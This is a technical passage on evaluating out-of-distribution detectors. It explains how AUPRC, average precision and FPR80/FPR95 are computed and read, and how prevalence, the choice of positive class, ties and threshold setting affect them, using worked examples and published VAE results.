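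Someone choosing a detector for a real system needs to consider more than a ranking measure such as AUROC. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the consequences of errors, the delay before detection, interpretability and computing requirements among the practical criteria. Likelihood regret, for example, could be too slow for a fast camera even if its AUROC were perfect.

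## Computing and reading AUPRC

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall (TPR). Like AUROC, it depends on the order of the scores, but it also depends on which class counts as positive and how many images of each class are in the test. An AUPRC of 0.27 in one paper can therefore be better than guessing, while 0.40 in another is worse.

### Average precision on the ten images

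Average precision is a common way to compute the area. It is the mean of the precision at each OOD image, with images ranked from highest score to lowest. In the ten-image example, the OOD images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the ID images score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| Score of the OOD image | Images flagged so far | OOD images among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
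| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.556 |

The mean of the last column is 0.911. As a formula, with $P_t$ and $R_t$ for precision and recall at threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_t (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

An ID image doesn't change recall, so it adds no term to the sum. It affects AUPRC only by lowering the precision at the OOD images ranked below it.

Making ID images the positives means reversing the sign of the score and starting from the other end of the list. The precisions at the five ID images are 1, 0.667, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.833, and their mean is 0.810.

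The same misplaced OOD image causes the errors in both calculations. It comes ninth when counting from the OOD end and lowers only the precision at its own rank. It comes second when counting from the ID end and lowers the precision at each of the four ID images after it. An error near the top of the list lowers average precision more than one near the bottom, whereas AUROC is 0.84 in both cases.

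With the wrong sign, average precision takes two further values:

| Positive class | Sign of the score | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | Correct | 0.84 | 0.911 |
| ID | Correct | 0.84 | 0.810 |
| OOD | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.421 |
| ID | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.392 |

Reversing a score changes its AUROC from $A$ to $1-A$, but no such rule exists for average precision. A reader who finds an average precision of 0.421 in a paper cannot calculate the reversed score's average precision from that value alone.

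### Why two programs can disagree

Some software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids under them, as one does for AUROC. On the ten images, this gives an AUPRC of 0.906 instead of 0.911 with OOD as positive, and 0.777 instead of 0.810 with ID as positive.

The gap can be much larger. The Python package ood-metrics includes an example with five inputs in which the only positive has the second-highest score. The average precision is 0.5, because the precision at that positive is one half, but the package returns an AUPRC of 0.25. It interpolates linearly between a precision of 0 at the highest-scoring input and 0.5 at the second.

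Joining the points of the curve with straight lines can also overstate a detector's performance. Suppose every image gets the same score, as when a computer rounds every likelihood to zero. The curve then has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 in a balanced test. Software usually adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. The score contains no information, but the area under the line between the two points is 0.75, while average precision is 0.5.

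Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* why the straight line is wrong. If a group of tied images contains one ID image for every OOD image, flagging more of the group adds both kinds at a steady rate. TPR and FPR therefore rise along a straight line, but precision follows a curve because it is a ratio of counts. In the example with identical scores, breaking the ties at random would give a precision of about 0.5 at every recall.

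Both methods are used for OOD detection. *metric utils*, a file of evaluation code on GitHub, uses average precision, while *Source code for detectors.eval*, from a Python library of detectors, integrates the curve. With 5,000 OOD images and few ties, each step in recall is 0.0002 wide and the two results are practically equal. They can differ more when groups are small or scores are tied, and naming the function in the paper can avoid this problem.

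### Which class the papers treat as positive

Liang and colleagues report both versions, as AUPR-In (ID as positive) and AUPR-Out (OOD as positive). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also show both when they compare two imaginary detectors on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Hendrycks and colleagues report only the version with OOD as positive, while Choi and colleagues, who proposed ROSE, take ID as positive. ROSE's AUPRC therefore can't be compared directly with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, even if the datasets and the proportions match.

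The two papers that shaped the VAE version of the test leave it unclear which class is positive. Ren and colleagues describe their metrics as being "for detecting OOD inputs", which suggests OOD. But they use the log likelihood ratio as the score, and a high ratio indicates an ID input. If they passed those values to a standard function without changing the sign, ID would have to be the positive class for the results to make sense.

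Xiao and colleagues do not say which class is positive in their description of the metrics either. The instructions for their public code say that each method's program saves the scores of ID and OOD samples in separate arrays, and that another program then computes the AUROC. They mention neither AUPRC nor a positive class. One of the paper's results gives an indirect clue, which the floor of AUPRC will help to interpret.

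### Prevalence and the value of guessing

A score that orders images at random spreads the OOD images roughly evenly through the list. Precision is then close to the prevalence $p$ at every threshold, and so is AUPRC. Random ordering therefore gives an AUPRC of about 0.5 in a balanced test. Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD image for every five ID images, which lowers this baseline to 1/6, or about 0.17.

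Their baseline for Tiny ImageNet, the highest class probability of a classifier, has an average AUPRC of 0.272, which is low but still better than guessing, as its AUROC of 0.649 confirms. In the balanced Fashion-MNIST/MNIST test of Ren and colleagues, WAIC has a higher AUPRC, 0.401, but is worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.221. Someone who compared the two AUPRCs without knowing the class proportions in each test would wrongly conclude that WAIC is the detector that works.

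### The lowest possible AUPRC

A completely inverted ranking has an AUROC of 0 but an AUPRC above 0. Once the threshold is low enough to flag every image, precision equals the prevalence for any detector, so there is always some area under the curve.

The size of this area follows from the definition of precision. In an inverted ranking, every ID image comes before the first OOD image. By the time the detector has caught a share $r$ of the OOD images, it has flagged all the ID images, which make up $1-p$ of the test, and a further $pr$ that are OOD. Precision at recall $r$ is therefore $pr/(pr + 1 - p)$, and averaging over all values of $r$ gives

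$$\int_0^1 \frac{pr}{pr+1-p}\,dr \;=\; 1 - (1-p)\int_0^1 \frac{dr}{pr+1-p} \;=\; 1 + \frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}$$

| Prevalence of OOD images | AUPRC of guessing | Lowest possible AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| 1/100 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa, Davis and colleagues, 2012) derives this floor. It also gives the exact version for a finite test with $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, which is the average of $i/(i+n)$ for $i$ from 1 to $m$. With five images in each group the floor is 0.354, and with 5,000 it is 0.307 again. The paper proposes subtracting the floor from AUPRC and dividing by 1 minus the floor, so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1 at any prevalence. However, guessing gets 0.28 on this scale in a balanced test and 0.09 when one image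 in six is positive, so you still need to know the proportions to tell whether a low value beats guessing.

Xiao and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.307 for the likelihood of their VAE on CIFAR-10/MNIST. This is the lowest possible value to three decimal places, which means the VAE assigned a higher likelihood to practically every digit than to practically every photograph. A reader who doesn't know the floor might mistake 0.307 for the score of a weak detector, but the AUROC of 0.008 makes the inversion obvious.

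Ren and colleagues report that PixelCNN++ likelihood has an AUPRC of 0.320 on both Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and CIFAR-10/SVHN, with AUROCs of 0.089 and 0.095. In a balanced test, AUPRC rises only from 0.307 for a completely inverted ranking to 0.5 for guessing, while AUROC rises from 0 to 0.5 over the same span. This wider range makes AUROC the better metric for studying inverted rankings.

We cannot infer the positive class from these very low values, because the minimum AUPRC in a balanced test is the same whichever class is positive, but the results on noise images give a clue. A noise image contains thousands of independent random values, which average out, so all noise images should get nearly the same complexity score. The PNG version of that score had an AUROC of 0.032 on CIFAR-10/noise. If the noise scores were almost identical, 96.8% of the photographs scored above the noise and 3.2%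 below it. The AUPRC should then be 0.313 with OOD as positive and 0.338 with ID as positive. Xiao and colleagues report 0.313 among their results for complexity scores on noise. OOD is therefore more likely to be the positive class in their work, but this is not proof, because it assumes that the noise scores were nearly identical.

### When OOD inputs are rare

Few real systems receive as many foreign inputs as familiar ones. Fortunately, one can convert the precision at any threshold to a different prevalence, because TPR and FPR do not depend on the proportions:

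$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a threshold correctly flags 80% of OOD images and wrongly flags 18% of ID images. If half of the inputs are OOD, precision is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.09), or 0.82. If only 1% are OOD, precision is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.178), or 0.04. At that 1% rate, 10,000 inputs would include 100 OOD images, and the detector would flag 80 of them along with 1,782 ID images.

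Published detectors show the same drop. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a plain CIFAR-10 classifier with one that they fine-tuned to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images, a method they call Outlier Exposure. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, the average FPR was 34.9% for the plain classifier and 9.5% after fine-tuning. The formula gives approximate precisions for three settings (approximate because the rates are averages over several OOD sets):

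| Prevalence | Plain classifier | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1/6, as in their test | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 1/100 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With one foreign image in a hundred, about ten out of eleven alarms from the better detector would still be false.

To convert a whole AUPRC to another prevalence, one can apply the same formula at every threshold and average the new precisions, or reweight the ID images in the calculation. If the test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, giving each ID image a weight of 99 represents an OOD prevalence of 1%. If it has five ID images for each OOD image, a weight of one fifth balances the groups. Both methods require the scores or the full curve, because two detectors with the same AUPRC at one prevalence can have different AUPRCs at another.

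The conversion becomes less reliable at low prevalence because it depends on a small number of false alarms. At a prevalence of 1% and a TPR of 80%, the FPR can be no more than about 0.8% if half of the alarms are to be correct. In a test with 5,000 ID images, that is 40 false alarms, and chance alone would typically shift this count by about six. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the maximum is four false alarms, which is too few for a useful estimate. A test meant to predict performance on rare inputs therefore needs many more ID images than OOD images. The conversion also assumes that the OOD inputs in use resemble those in the test, which adding ID images does not ensure.

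### What a balanced AUPRC adds

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC distinguishes between missed OOD images and false alarms. Detector A, the hypothetical detector described earlier, misses some OOD images because it cannot distinguish a tenth of them from ID images, though it ranks the rest above every ID image. Detector B raises false alarms because it cannot distinguish 10% of ID images from OOD images, though it scores the other 90% below every OOD image.

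| | AUROC | AUPRC, OOD positive | AUPRC, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.968 | 0.909 |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.968 |

Detector A has the higher AUPRC when OOD is the positive class, because false alarms at the top of the list lower the result the most. If ID is positive instead, the most damaging errors are OOD images that look very familiar, so B scores higher. Reporting only one version therefore gives more weight to one of these two kinds of error, perhaps unintentionally.

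In the Fashion-MNIST/MNIST results of Ren and colleagues, AUPRC adds almost no information for the eleven methods with an AUROC above 0.7. Both metrics rank these methods in the same order, and the two values for each method differ by at most 0.032.

Their bacteria results are less uniform. A classifier's highest class probability has the higher AUROC (0.634, against 0.626 for the likelihood), but the likelihood has the higher AUPRC (0.613, against 0.599). The standard errors are 0.003 or less, so the disagreement is probably real. If OOD is the positive class, the higher AUPRC suggests that the likelihood raises fewer false alarms among the sequences it ranks as most likely to be OOD. If ID is the positive class, it suggests that there are fewer OOD sequences among those the likelihood ranks as most likely to be ID. A reader can't tell which interpretation applies without knowing the positive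 class.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which the class is known. They compared the highest class probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a confidence branch, a second output of the network that estimates how far to trust the classification. The branch had a better AUROC (0.869 against 0.844) and a better FPR95 (38.7% against 49.3%), but a worse AUPRC (0.486 against 0.519). It seems to have been better at catching the last few OOD images but to have raised more false alarms among its most confident detections. These figures are averages over several OOD sets, so one unusual set could explain part of the conflict between the metrics.

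### The dispute over rare positives

Many researchers choose AUPRC because they expect positives to be rare. Hendrycks and colleagues give this reason, noting that the metric accounts for the frequency of anomalies. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it better than AUROC.

Davis and Goadrich argue that precision-recall curves are more informative when one class is much larger than the other. If a detector catches 80 of the 100 OOD images in a set of 10,000, going from 100 to 200 false alarms lowers precision from 0.44 to 0.29 but raises FPR by only one percentage point, which is hard to see on an ROC curve. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's on a given dataset, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, and vice versa. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank detectors differently only if the curves cross, as those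 of A and B do.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and on data with ten times as many negatives as positives. The ROC curves were the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curves were lower on the imbalanced data because a larger share of the positive predictions were false. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that a good-looking ROC curve can mislead people about how a classifier will perform on such data.

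At a prevalence of 1%, Detector A has an AUPRC of 0.90 and Detector B has an AUPRC of 0.09, although both still have an AUROC of 0.95. B is close to useless for someone who has to check every alarm by hand, which can't be seen from its AUROC.

McDermott, Zhang, Hansen and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that the metrics differ in how they weight false positives. Set the threshold at the score of each OOD image in turn, and let $F$ be the share of all images that the detector flags there. With a bar for the average over these thresholds,

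$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \overline{\mathrm{FPR}}, \qquad \mathrm{AP} = 1 - (1-p)\,\overline{\left(\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{F}\right)}$$

Because precision divides by $F$, a false positive lowers it more at the top of the list, where the detector flags few images. Suppose a test has five images of each kind, with an ID image ranked first and an OOD image second. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.10. In the ten-image example, swapping the misplaced OOD image at rank nine with the ID image at rank eight raises average precision by only 0.014. Each swap raises AUROC by 0.04.

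McDermott and colleagues argue that the rarity of positives doesn't make errors at the top of the ranking more important. The importance of those errors depends on how people use the scores. They also show that favouring the top can be unfair when a test combines several groups. If two hospitals share a detector and foreign scans are common in one and rare in the other, tuning for AUPRC tends to favour improvements at the hospital where they are common. McDermott and colleagues also surveyed the literature and found that papers often claim AUPRC is superior with little evidence or with citations that do not support the claim.

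Precision is still useful despite this objection. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone cannot settle the choice of metric, but the example of A and B shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If a technician examines the hundred most suspicious images each day, AUPRC gives suitable weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, which waste the technician's time. AUPRC is less suitable for an automatic filter in front of a medical classifier. Detector A would let a tenth of the foreign scans through unless it also rejected many familiar ones, and its AUPRC of 0.90 would make that easy to overlook.

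The argument for using AUPRC when positives are rare barely applies to the usual VAE test, where half the images are OOD. A and B have balanced AUPRCs of 0.968 and 0.909, but this modest gap doesn't show that they would get 0.90 and 0.09 at a prevalence of 1%. Papers that use AUPRC because OOD inputs are rare should compute it at the expected prevalence and state that prevalence next to the result.

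## Computing and reading FPR80

FPR80 describes a detector at a single threshold, the one that catches 80% of the positives. It is the share of negatives that this threshold also catches, so lower is better. With OOD as the positive class, the calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the scores of the OOD images from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the list until it covers 80% of the OOD images, and use the last score reached as the threshold. With 5,000 OOD images, this is the 4,000th highest score.
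3. Count the ID images that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the number of ID images.

In the ten-image example, the OOD images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the ID images score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. A threshold of 6 catches four of the five OOD images and none of the ID images, so FPR80 is 0, and it would be 0 whatever the fifth OOD image scored. That image scores lower than four of the ID images. To catch it, the threshold has to drop to 1, which also flags those four and raises the FPR to 0.8.

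A detector can therefore have a perfect FPR80 without being perfect. The "detection error" that Liang and colleagues report shows this, because it averages the miss rate and the FPR at a fixed TPR. It can't fall below 2.5% at the 95% TPR they use, or below 10% at 80% TPR. In the ten-image example it is 10%.

A score that orders images at random has an FPR80 of about 0.8, as does a score tested on a dataset against itself. Values above 0.8 mean that the threshold flags a larger share of ID images than of OOD images. For example, reversing the sign of the ten scores raises FPR80 from 0 to 1.

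Guessing gives an FPR80 of 0.8, so every result worse than guessing at this threshold falls between 0.8 and 1. This narrow range makes FPR80 a poor measure of how badly a ranking is inverted. In the Fashion-MNIST/MNIST results that Havtorn and colleagues compiled, the ELBO of their hierarchical VAE and a classifier trained to recognise perturbed images have AUROCs of 0.268 and 0.455, but their FPR80 values are nearly equal, at 0.882 and 0.886.

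### Two meanings of the same name

As with FPR95, the meaning of FPR80 depends on which class is positive. If OOD is positive, FPR80 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 80% of OOD inputs. If ID is positive, it is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the detector accepts 80% of ID inputs.

In the ten-image example, the first version of FPR80 is 0. The second is 0.2, because accepting the ID images with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4 also means accepting the OOD image with a score of 1.

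Both can be read from the ROC curve with OOD as the positive class. The first is the FPR where the curve reaches a TPR of 0.8. The second is 1 minus the TPR where the curve reaches an FPR of 0.2.

Ren and colleagues don't make clear which class is positive, so the FPR80 of 0.066 for their likelihood ratio on CIFAR-10/SVHN could mean either that it wrongly flags 6.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs while catching 80% of the SVHN house numbers, or that it wrongly accepts 6.6% of the house numbers while accepting 80% of the photographs. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) lists the AUPRC from the same experiment with in-distribution as the positive class. This suggests the second reading, but it is their interpretation of Ren and colleagues' result.

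### 80% against 95%

Two detectors with the same AUROC can change places when the TPR level moves from 80% to 95%. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

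$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. An AUROC of 0.90 requires $\mu = 1.2816\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so $\mu$ is 1.812 for $\sigma=1$ and 2.866 for $\sigma=2$.

With OOD as positive, the threshold that catches a share $q$ of the OOD images lies $z_q$ standard deviations below their mean, where $z_{0.80}=0.842$ and $z_{0.95}=1.645$. The FPR is the share of ID scores above it:

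$$t_q = \mu - z_q\,\sigma, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_q = 1-\Phi(t_q)$$

For $\sigma=1$, the 80% threshold is 1.812 − 0.842 = 0.970, and 17% of ID scores are higher. For $\sigma=2$, it is 2.866 − 1.683 = 1.183, and 12% are higher. The 95% thresholds are 0.167 for $\sigma=1$ and −0.424 for $\sigma=2$. The last two rows of the table use a threshold set on the ID scores instead.

| | OOD standard deviation 1 | OOD standard deviation 2 |
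|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR80, OOD positive | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| FPR95, OOD positive | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| FPR80, ID positive | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| FPR95, ID positive | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The wider distribution has more OOD images scoring far above the ID images, but also a longer tail of OOD images that overlaps the ID scores. A threshold that detects 80% of the OOD images excludes most of that tail. Detecting 95% requires a threshold below the average ID score. The two ROC curves cross at a TPR of about 85%, so at the usual levels of 80% and 95%, the wider distribution has a lower FPR at the first and a higher FPR at the second.

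The choice of positive class can also reverse the detectors' ranking by FPR95. With OOD as positive, the first detector has the better FPR95 (0.43 against 0.66), but with ID as positive, the second does (0.27 against 0.43).

A small group of undetectable OOD images has an even stronger effect. Suppose detector A can't distinguish a tenth of OOD images from ID images but ranks the rest above every ID image. Its FPR80 is 0, but its FPR95 is 0.5, because catching 95% of OOD images means catching half of the difficult tenth, and the threshold that does so also flags half of all ID images. Detector B can't distinguish a tenth of ID images from OOD images but ranks the rest below every OOD image. Its FPR80 is 0.08 and its FPR95 is 0.095. A is therefore better on FPR80 and B is much better on FPR95, although both have an AUROC of 0.95.

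FPR80 can also add very little to AUROC. If both groups of scores are normal with equal spread, one follows from the other:

$$\mathrm{FPR80} = \Phi\big(0.842 - \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\big)$$

Three of the classifier-based methods that Ren and colleagues tested on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST come close to this formula:

| Method | AUROC | FPR80 from the formula | FPR80 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
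| ODIN | 0.752 | 0.452 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.252 | 0.240 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

For these methods, the formula estimates the FPR80 from the AUROC to within about two percentage points. An FPR80 far from the formula's estimate is more informative, because it suggests that the scores have unequal spreads or unusual tails.

### What happens with real hierarchical VAEs

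Williamson and colleagues report both levels for their hierarchical VAEs. The table shows four of the models they trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST. The first column gives the number of latent dimensions in each of the three layers, starting with the layer next to the image. The other columns give means and standard deviations, presumably over repeated training runs.

| Latent dimensions | AUROC | FPR80 | FPR95 |
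|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 13, 13 | 0.905 ± 0.023 | 0.144 ± 0.032 | 0.476 ± 0.138 |
| 8, 16, 8 | 0.917 ± 0.020 | 0.149 ± 0.0003 | 0.367 ± 0.061 |
| 10, 11, 11 | 0.914 ± 0.004 | 0.104 ± 0.017 | 0.414 ± 0.169 |
| 8, 10, 14 | 0.925 ± 0.022 | 0.122 ± 0.037 | 0.312 ± 0.103 |

The first two models have nearly equal FPR80 values, but their FPR95 values differ by 11 percentage points. Of the last two, the 10, 11, 11 model has the lower FPR80, but the 8, 10, 14 model has the lower FPR95.

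The averages show that a reader can't infer FPR95 from FPR80, but they don't establish that either swap is a stable property of the architectures. The gap of 0.11 between the first two models is smaller than the standard deviation of the first model's FPR95, and the results for the last two overlap at both levels. The spread of 0.0003 is about a hundred times smaller than the first model's, which is hard to believe for separately trained networks, so it isn't good evidence of unusual precision.

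FPR95 also varies more than FPR80 in every row, partly because the ROC curve is flatter at a TPR of 95% than at 80%. In the case of normal score distributions with equal spreads, raising the TPR by one percentage point adds about 0.9 points to the FPR at the 80% level, but 3.8 points at the 95% level. A slight change in the scores of the most ordinary-looking OOD images can therefore change FPR95 a lot.

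The same steepness magnifies the error from testing on a limited number of images. With $m$ OOD images, $n$ ID images and $s$ for the change in FPR per unit of TPR, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n} + s^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

The first part comes from counting a limited number of ID images, and the second from estimating the threshold with a limited number of OOD images. With 5,000 images in each group, the normal case gives a standard error of 0.007 for FPR80 and 0.014 for FPR95. Williamson and colleagues use 10,000 images per dataset, which would reduce these to about 0.005 and 0.010. Most of the variation in their FPR95 therefore probably comes from training rather than from the choice of test images.

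The conflict between levels also affects one of their recommended models. For CIFAR-10, they favour a model with 170, 43 and 11 latent dimensions over one with 128, 64 and 32. On SVHN, the favoured model has a slightly lower FPR80 (0.236 against 0.238) but a higher FPR95 (0.460 against 0.428). Both differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.12 to 0.31, so neither is strong evidence for one model over the other.

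The overall score for each model is the average of AUROC, AUPRC, 1 − FPR80 and 1 − FPR95. On MNIST, the first two models in the table score 0.800 and 0.830. About nine tenths of this gap comes from FPR95, the metric that varies most between runs, so it is safer to show the four numbers separately.

### Why so many results are zero

FPR80 is 0 whenever 80% of the OOD images score above every ID image. The other 20% can rank anywhere, so a detector can have an FPR80 of 0 and an AUROC as low as 0.8. On an easy dataset, many detectors meet this condition and tie at 0.

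All nine Fashion-MNIST models tested by Williamson and colleagues have an FPR80 of 0 on Omniglot, and seven have an FPR80 that rounds to 0 on notMNIST. One of those seven has an FPR95 of 0.011 on notMNIST, a small weakness that FPR80 does not show. On Omniglot, FPR95 is also 0 for every model, so neither level distinguishes them.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for a strict threshold because it allows clear comparisons among strong detectors. They add that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be very useful in practice. Results from Mahmood and colleagues support the first point. Their non-VAE detector uses one network to estimate the gradient of the log density at ten levels of added noise and a second model to learn which gradient sizes are normal for ID images. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the version that compares each image with its nearest neighbours has an FPR80 of 0.7% and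 an FPR95 of 4.1%. They report FPR80 only to match Ren and colleagues.

A harder dataset may separate detectors better than a stricter level does. Two other versions of this detector both have an FPR95 of 0.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN (another set of scene photographs), so these datasets don't separate them. On SVHN, their FPR95s are 11.4% and 8.6%. The nearest-neighbour version was slightly worse on the three easier datasets but is the best of the three versions on SVHN.

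The true FPR can be above zero even when the measured FPR is zero. If none of 1,000 ID images crosses a fixed threshold, the true FPR could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 false alarms a day in a system that handles a million ID inputs daily.

### Steps, ties and interpolation

The TPR rises in steps, and 80% may fall between two of them. With eight OOD images, detecting six gives a TPR of 75% and detecting seven gives 87.5%. Some code might use the first threshold that reaches at least 80%, some might use the threshold with the closest TPR, and some might interpolate linearly between the two points. With 5,000 OOD images, each step is 0.02 percentage points, so the choice hardly matters unless there are tied scores.

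FPR80 can also be ambiguous when several points on the ROC curve have a TPR of exactly 80%. In the ten-image example, the TPR stays at 0.8 while the FPR goes from 0 to 0.8. The highest threshold that reaches 80% gives an FPR80 of 0, but a program that returns the last matching point gives 0.8. The difference is this large because the example has so few images. In a large test it is usually small, because only a few ID images usually lie between one OOD image and the next.

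Ties can affect FPR80 in tests of any size, because a threshold flags either all images with the same score or none of them. Suppose coarse rounding gives a score of 5 to the OOD image that scored 6 and to the ID images that scored 5 and 4. Flagging the fourth OOD image now requires flagging both ID images too, so FPR80 rises from 0 to 0.4. Breaking the tie at random would give an average FPR80 of 0.2.

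If every image gets the same score, a threshold can only flag all the images or none of them. Reaching at least 80% of OOD images then means flagging every ID image too, so FPR80 is 1. Interpolating between these two points on the ROC curve gives 0.8, the correct value for a score with no information. A paper should therefore state its rule for ties, especially for scores such as ROSE that often produce them.

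### Setting a threshold without OOD images

With OOD as the positive class, the FPR80 threshold depends on OOD images that a user doesn't have, and it changes from one OOD dataset to the next. If the two normal distributions above were OOD datasets for the same detector, their FPR80 thresholds would be 0.97 and 1.18.

Mahmood and colleagues address this by also testing on a pool of 48,925 images from several OOD datasets, which requires a single threshold for the whole pool. If ID is the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for every OOD dataset even without pooling.

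The alternative suggested by Havtorn and colleagues is to start from a tolerated false alarm rate. Take a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and a tolerated rate of 5%:

1. Set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that played no part in training or in choosing the model.
2. Compute their scores, and use the 250th highest score as the threshold.
3. Flag every new image that scores above it.

If there are no ties, a new ID image is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in a ranking with the 5,000 held-out images, so the probability that it is in the top 250 is 250/5,001, or almost exactly 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution. However, this rate is an average over possible held-out samples. For a single sample of this size, the true false alarm rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 5%.

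The number to report for each OOD dataset is the TPR at 5% FPR, which is the share of OOD images detected at this threshold, along with the FPR on fresh ID images. In the two normal cases, the threshold is 1.645 and the TPRs are 57% and 73%. The miss rates, 43% and 27%, equal FPR95 with ID as positive. That version of FPR95 therefore describes a threshold that a user could set, whereas the FPR80 values of 0.17 and 0.12 are false alarm rates above the 5% that this user allows.

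Published FPR80 values can still give a partial answer. If FPR80 with OOD as the positive class is at most 0.05, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches at least 80% of the OOD images. The hierarchical likelihood ratio of Havtorn and colleagues has an FPR80 of 0.036 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST, so it meets this condition if OOD is their positive class, as their advice about thresholds implies. Their best FPR80 for the ratio on CIFAR-10/SVHN is 0.172, so at a 5% false alarm rate it would catch less than 80% of the SVHN images. Calculating the exact share requires the ROC curve.

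Havtorn and colleagues also describe a more complicated detector for practical use. It computes the ratio at every level of the hierarchy and flags an image if any ratio differs significantly from its distribution on ID test images. Each extra level adds another chance of a false alarm. With three levels and a 5% false alarm rate at each, the total rate could be as high as 15%, and would be 14.3% if the levels were independent. To keep the total at 5%, one can combine the levels into a single score, such as the largest standardised deviation, and set the threshold on that score.

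The 5% rate is only an example. At that rate, a system that receives 10,000 ordinary images a day would raise 500 false alarms. If its operators can check only 100, the rate has to be 1%, which raises the threshold in the normal cases to 2.326 and lowers the TPR to 30% and 61%. When foreign inputs are rare, most alarms may still be false even at 1%.

In safety-critical systems, the limit should be based on an analysis of possible harm. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers derive each component's safety requirements from those of the whole system by examining how the component could contribute to a hazard. For an OOD detector, this analysis would have to cover both missed OOD inputs and false alarms. Engineers can use held-out ID data to control only the false alarm rate. They have to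 estimate the miss rate by testing the detector on the kinds of foreign input they can anticipate, and it may be higher for other kinds.

The chosen false alarm rate also holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the held-out images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and they also list blurred cameras and unexpectedly heavy rain or fog as causes of such shifts. A threshold set on clear daytime images could flag far more than 5% of ordinary night scenes. These are false alarms if the system is supposed to work at night, and the engineers then need to add night scenes to the held-out data and set the threshold again.

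## Tuning, baselines and repeated runs

Most OOD scores have their own settings, such as the layer of a hierarchical VAE or the share of pixels to corrupt for a background model. If researchers choose these settings by looking at the OOD test images, they are testing a detector that they could not have built without those images. Results also depend on details of the VAE and vary between training runs, often by more than the difference in results between two competing scores.

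### How OOD test images enter the result

Havtorn and colleagues compute their hierarchical likelihood ratio for several values of $k$, the number of lower layers that the decoder fills in. For each OOD dataset, they report the $k$ with the highest AUROC. With the same Fashion-MNIST model, they use $k=1$ for MNIST, notMNIST, KMNIST and inverted Omniglot, but $k=2$ for ordinary Omniglot and both versions of SmallNORB. Inverting the brightness of Omniglot therefore changes the best $k$. Even a choice between two values can decide whether the score works. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the average ratio puts the datasets in the wrong order with $k=1$ and in the right order with $k=2$.

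Their rule for practical use needs no OOD images. It flags an image if its ratio is unusual for any $k$, and if the ratio is unusual for several, it selects the $k$ with the largest difference. The published figures come from a different detector, and they don't report this rule's AUROC. They expect that choosing $k$ for each image could improve performance slightly, but it could also make performance worse. For example, suppose OOD images stand out for only one of two values of $k$, with an AUROC of 0.964, and the two ratios are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Using the larger of the two standardised ratios would lower the AUROC to about 0.94, because the uninformative ratio is sometimes high for an ID image.

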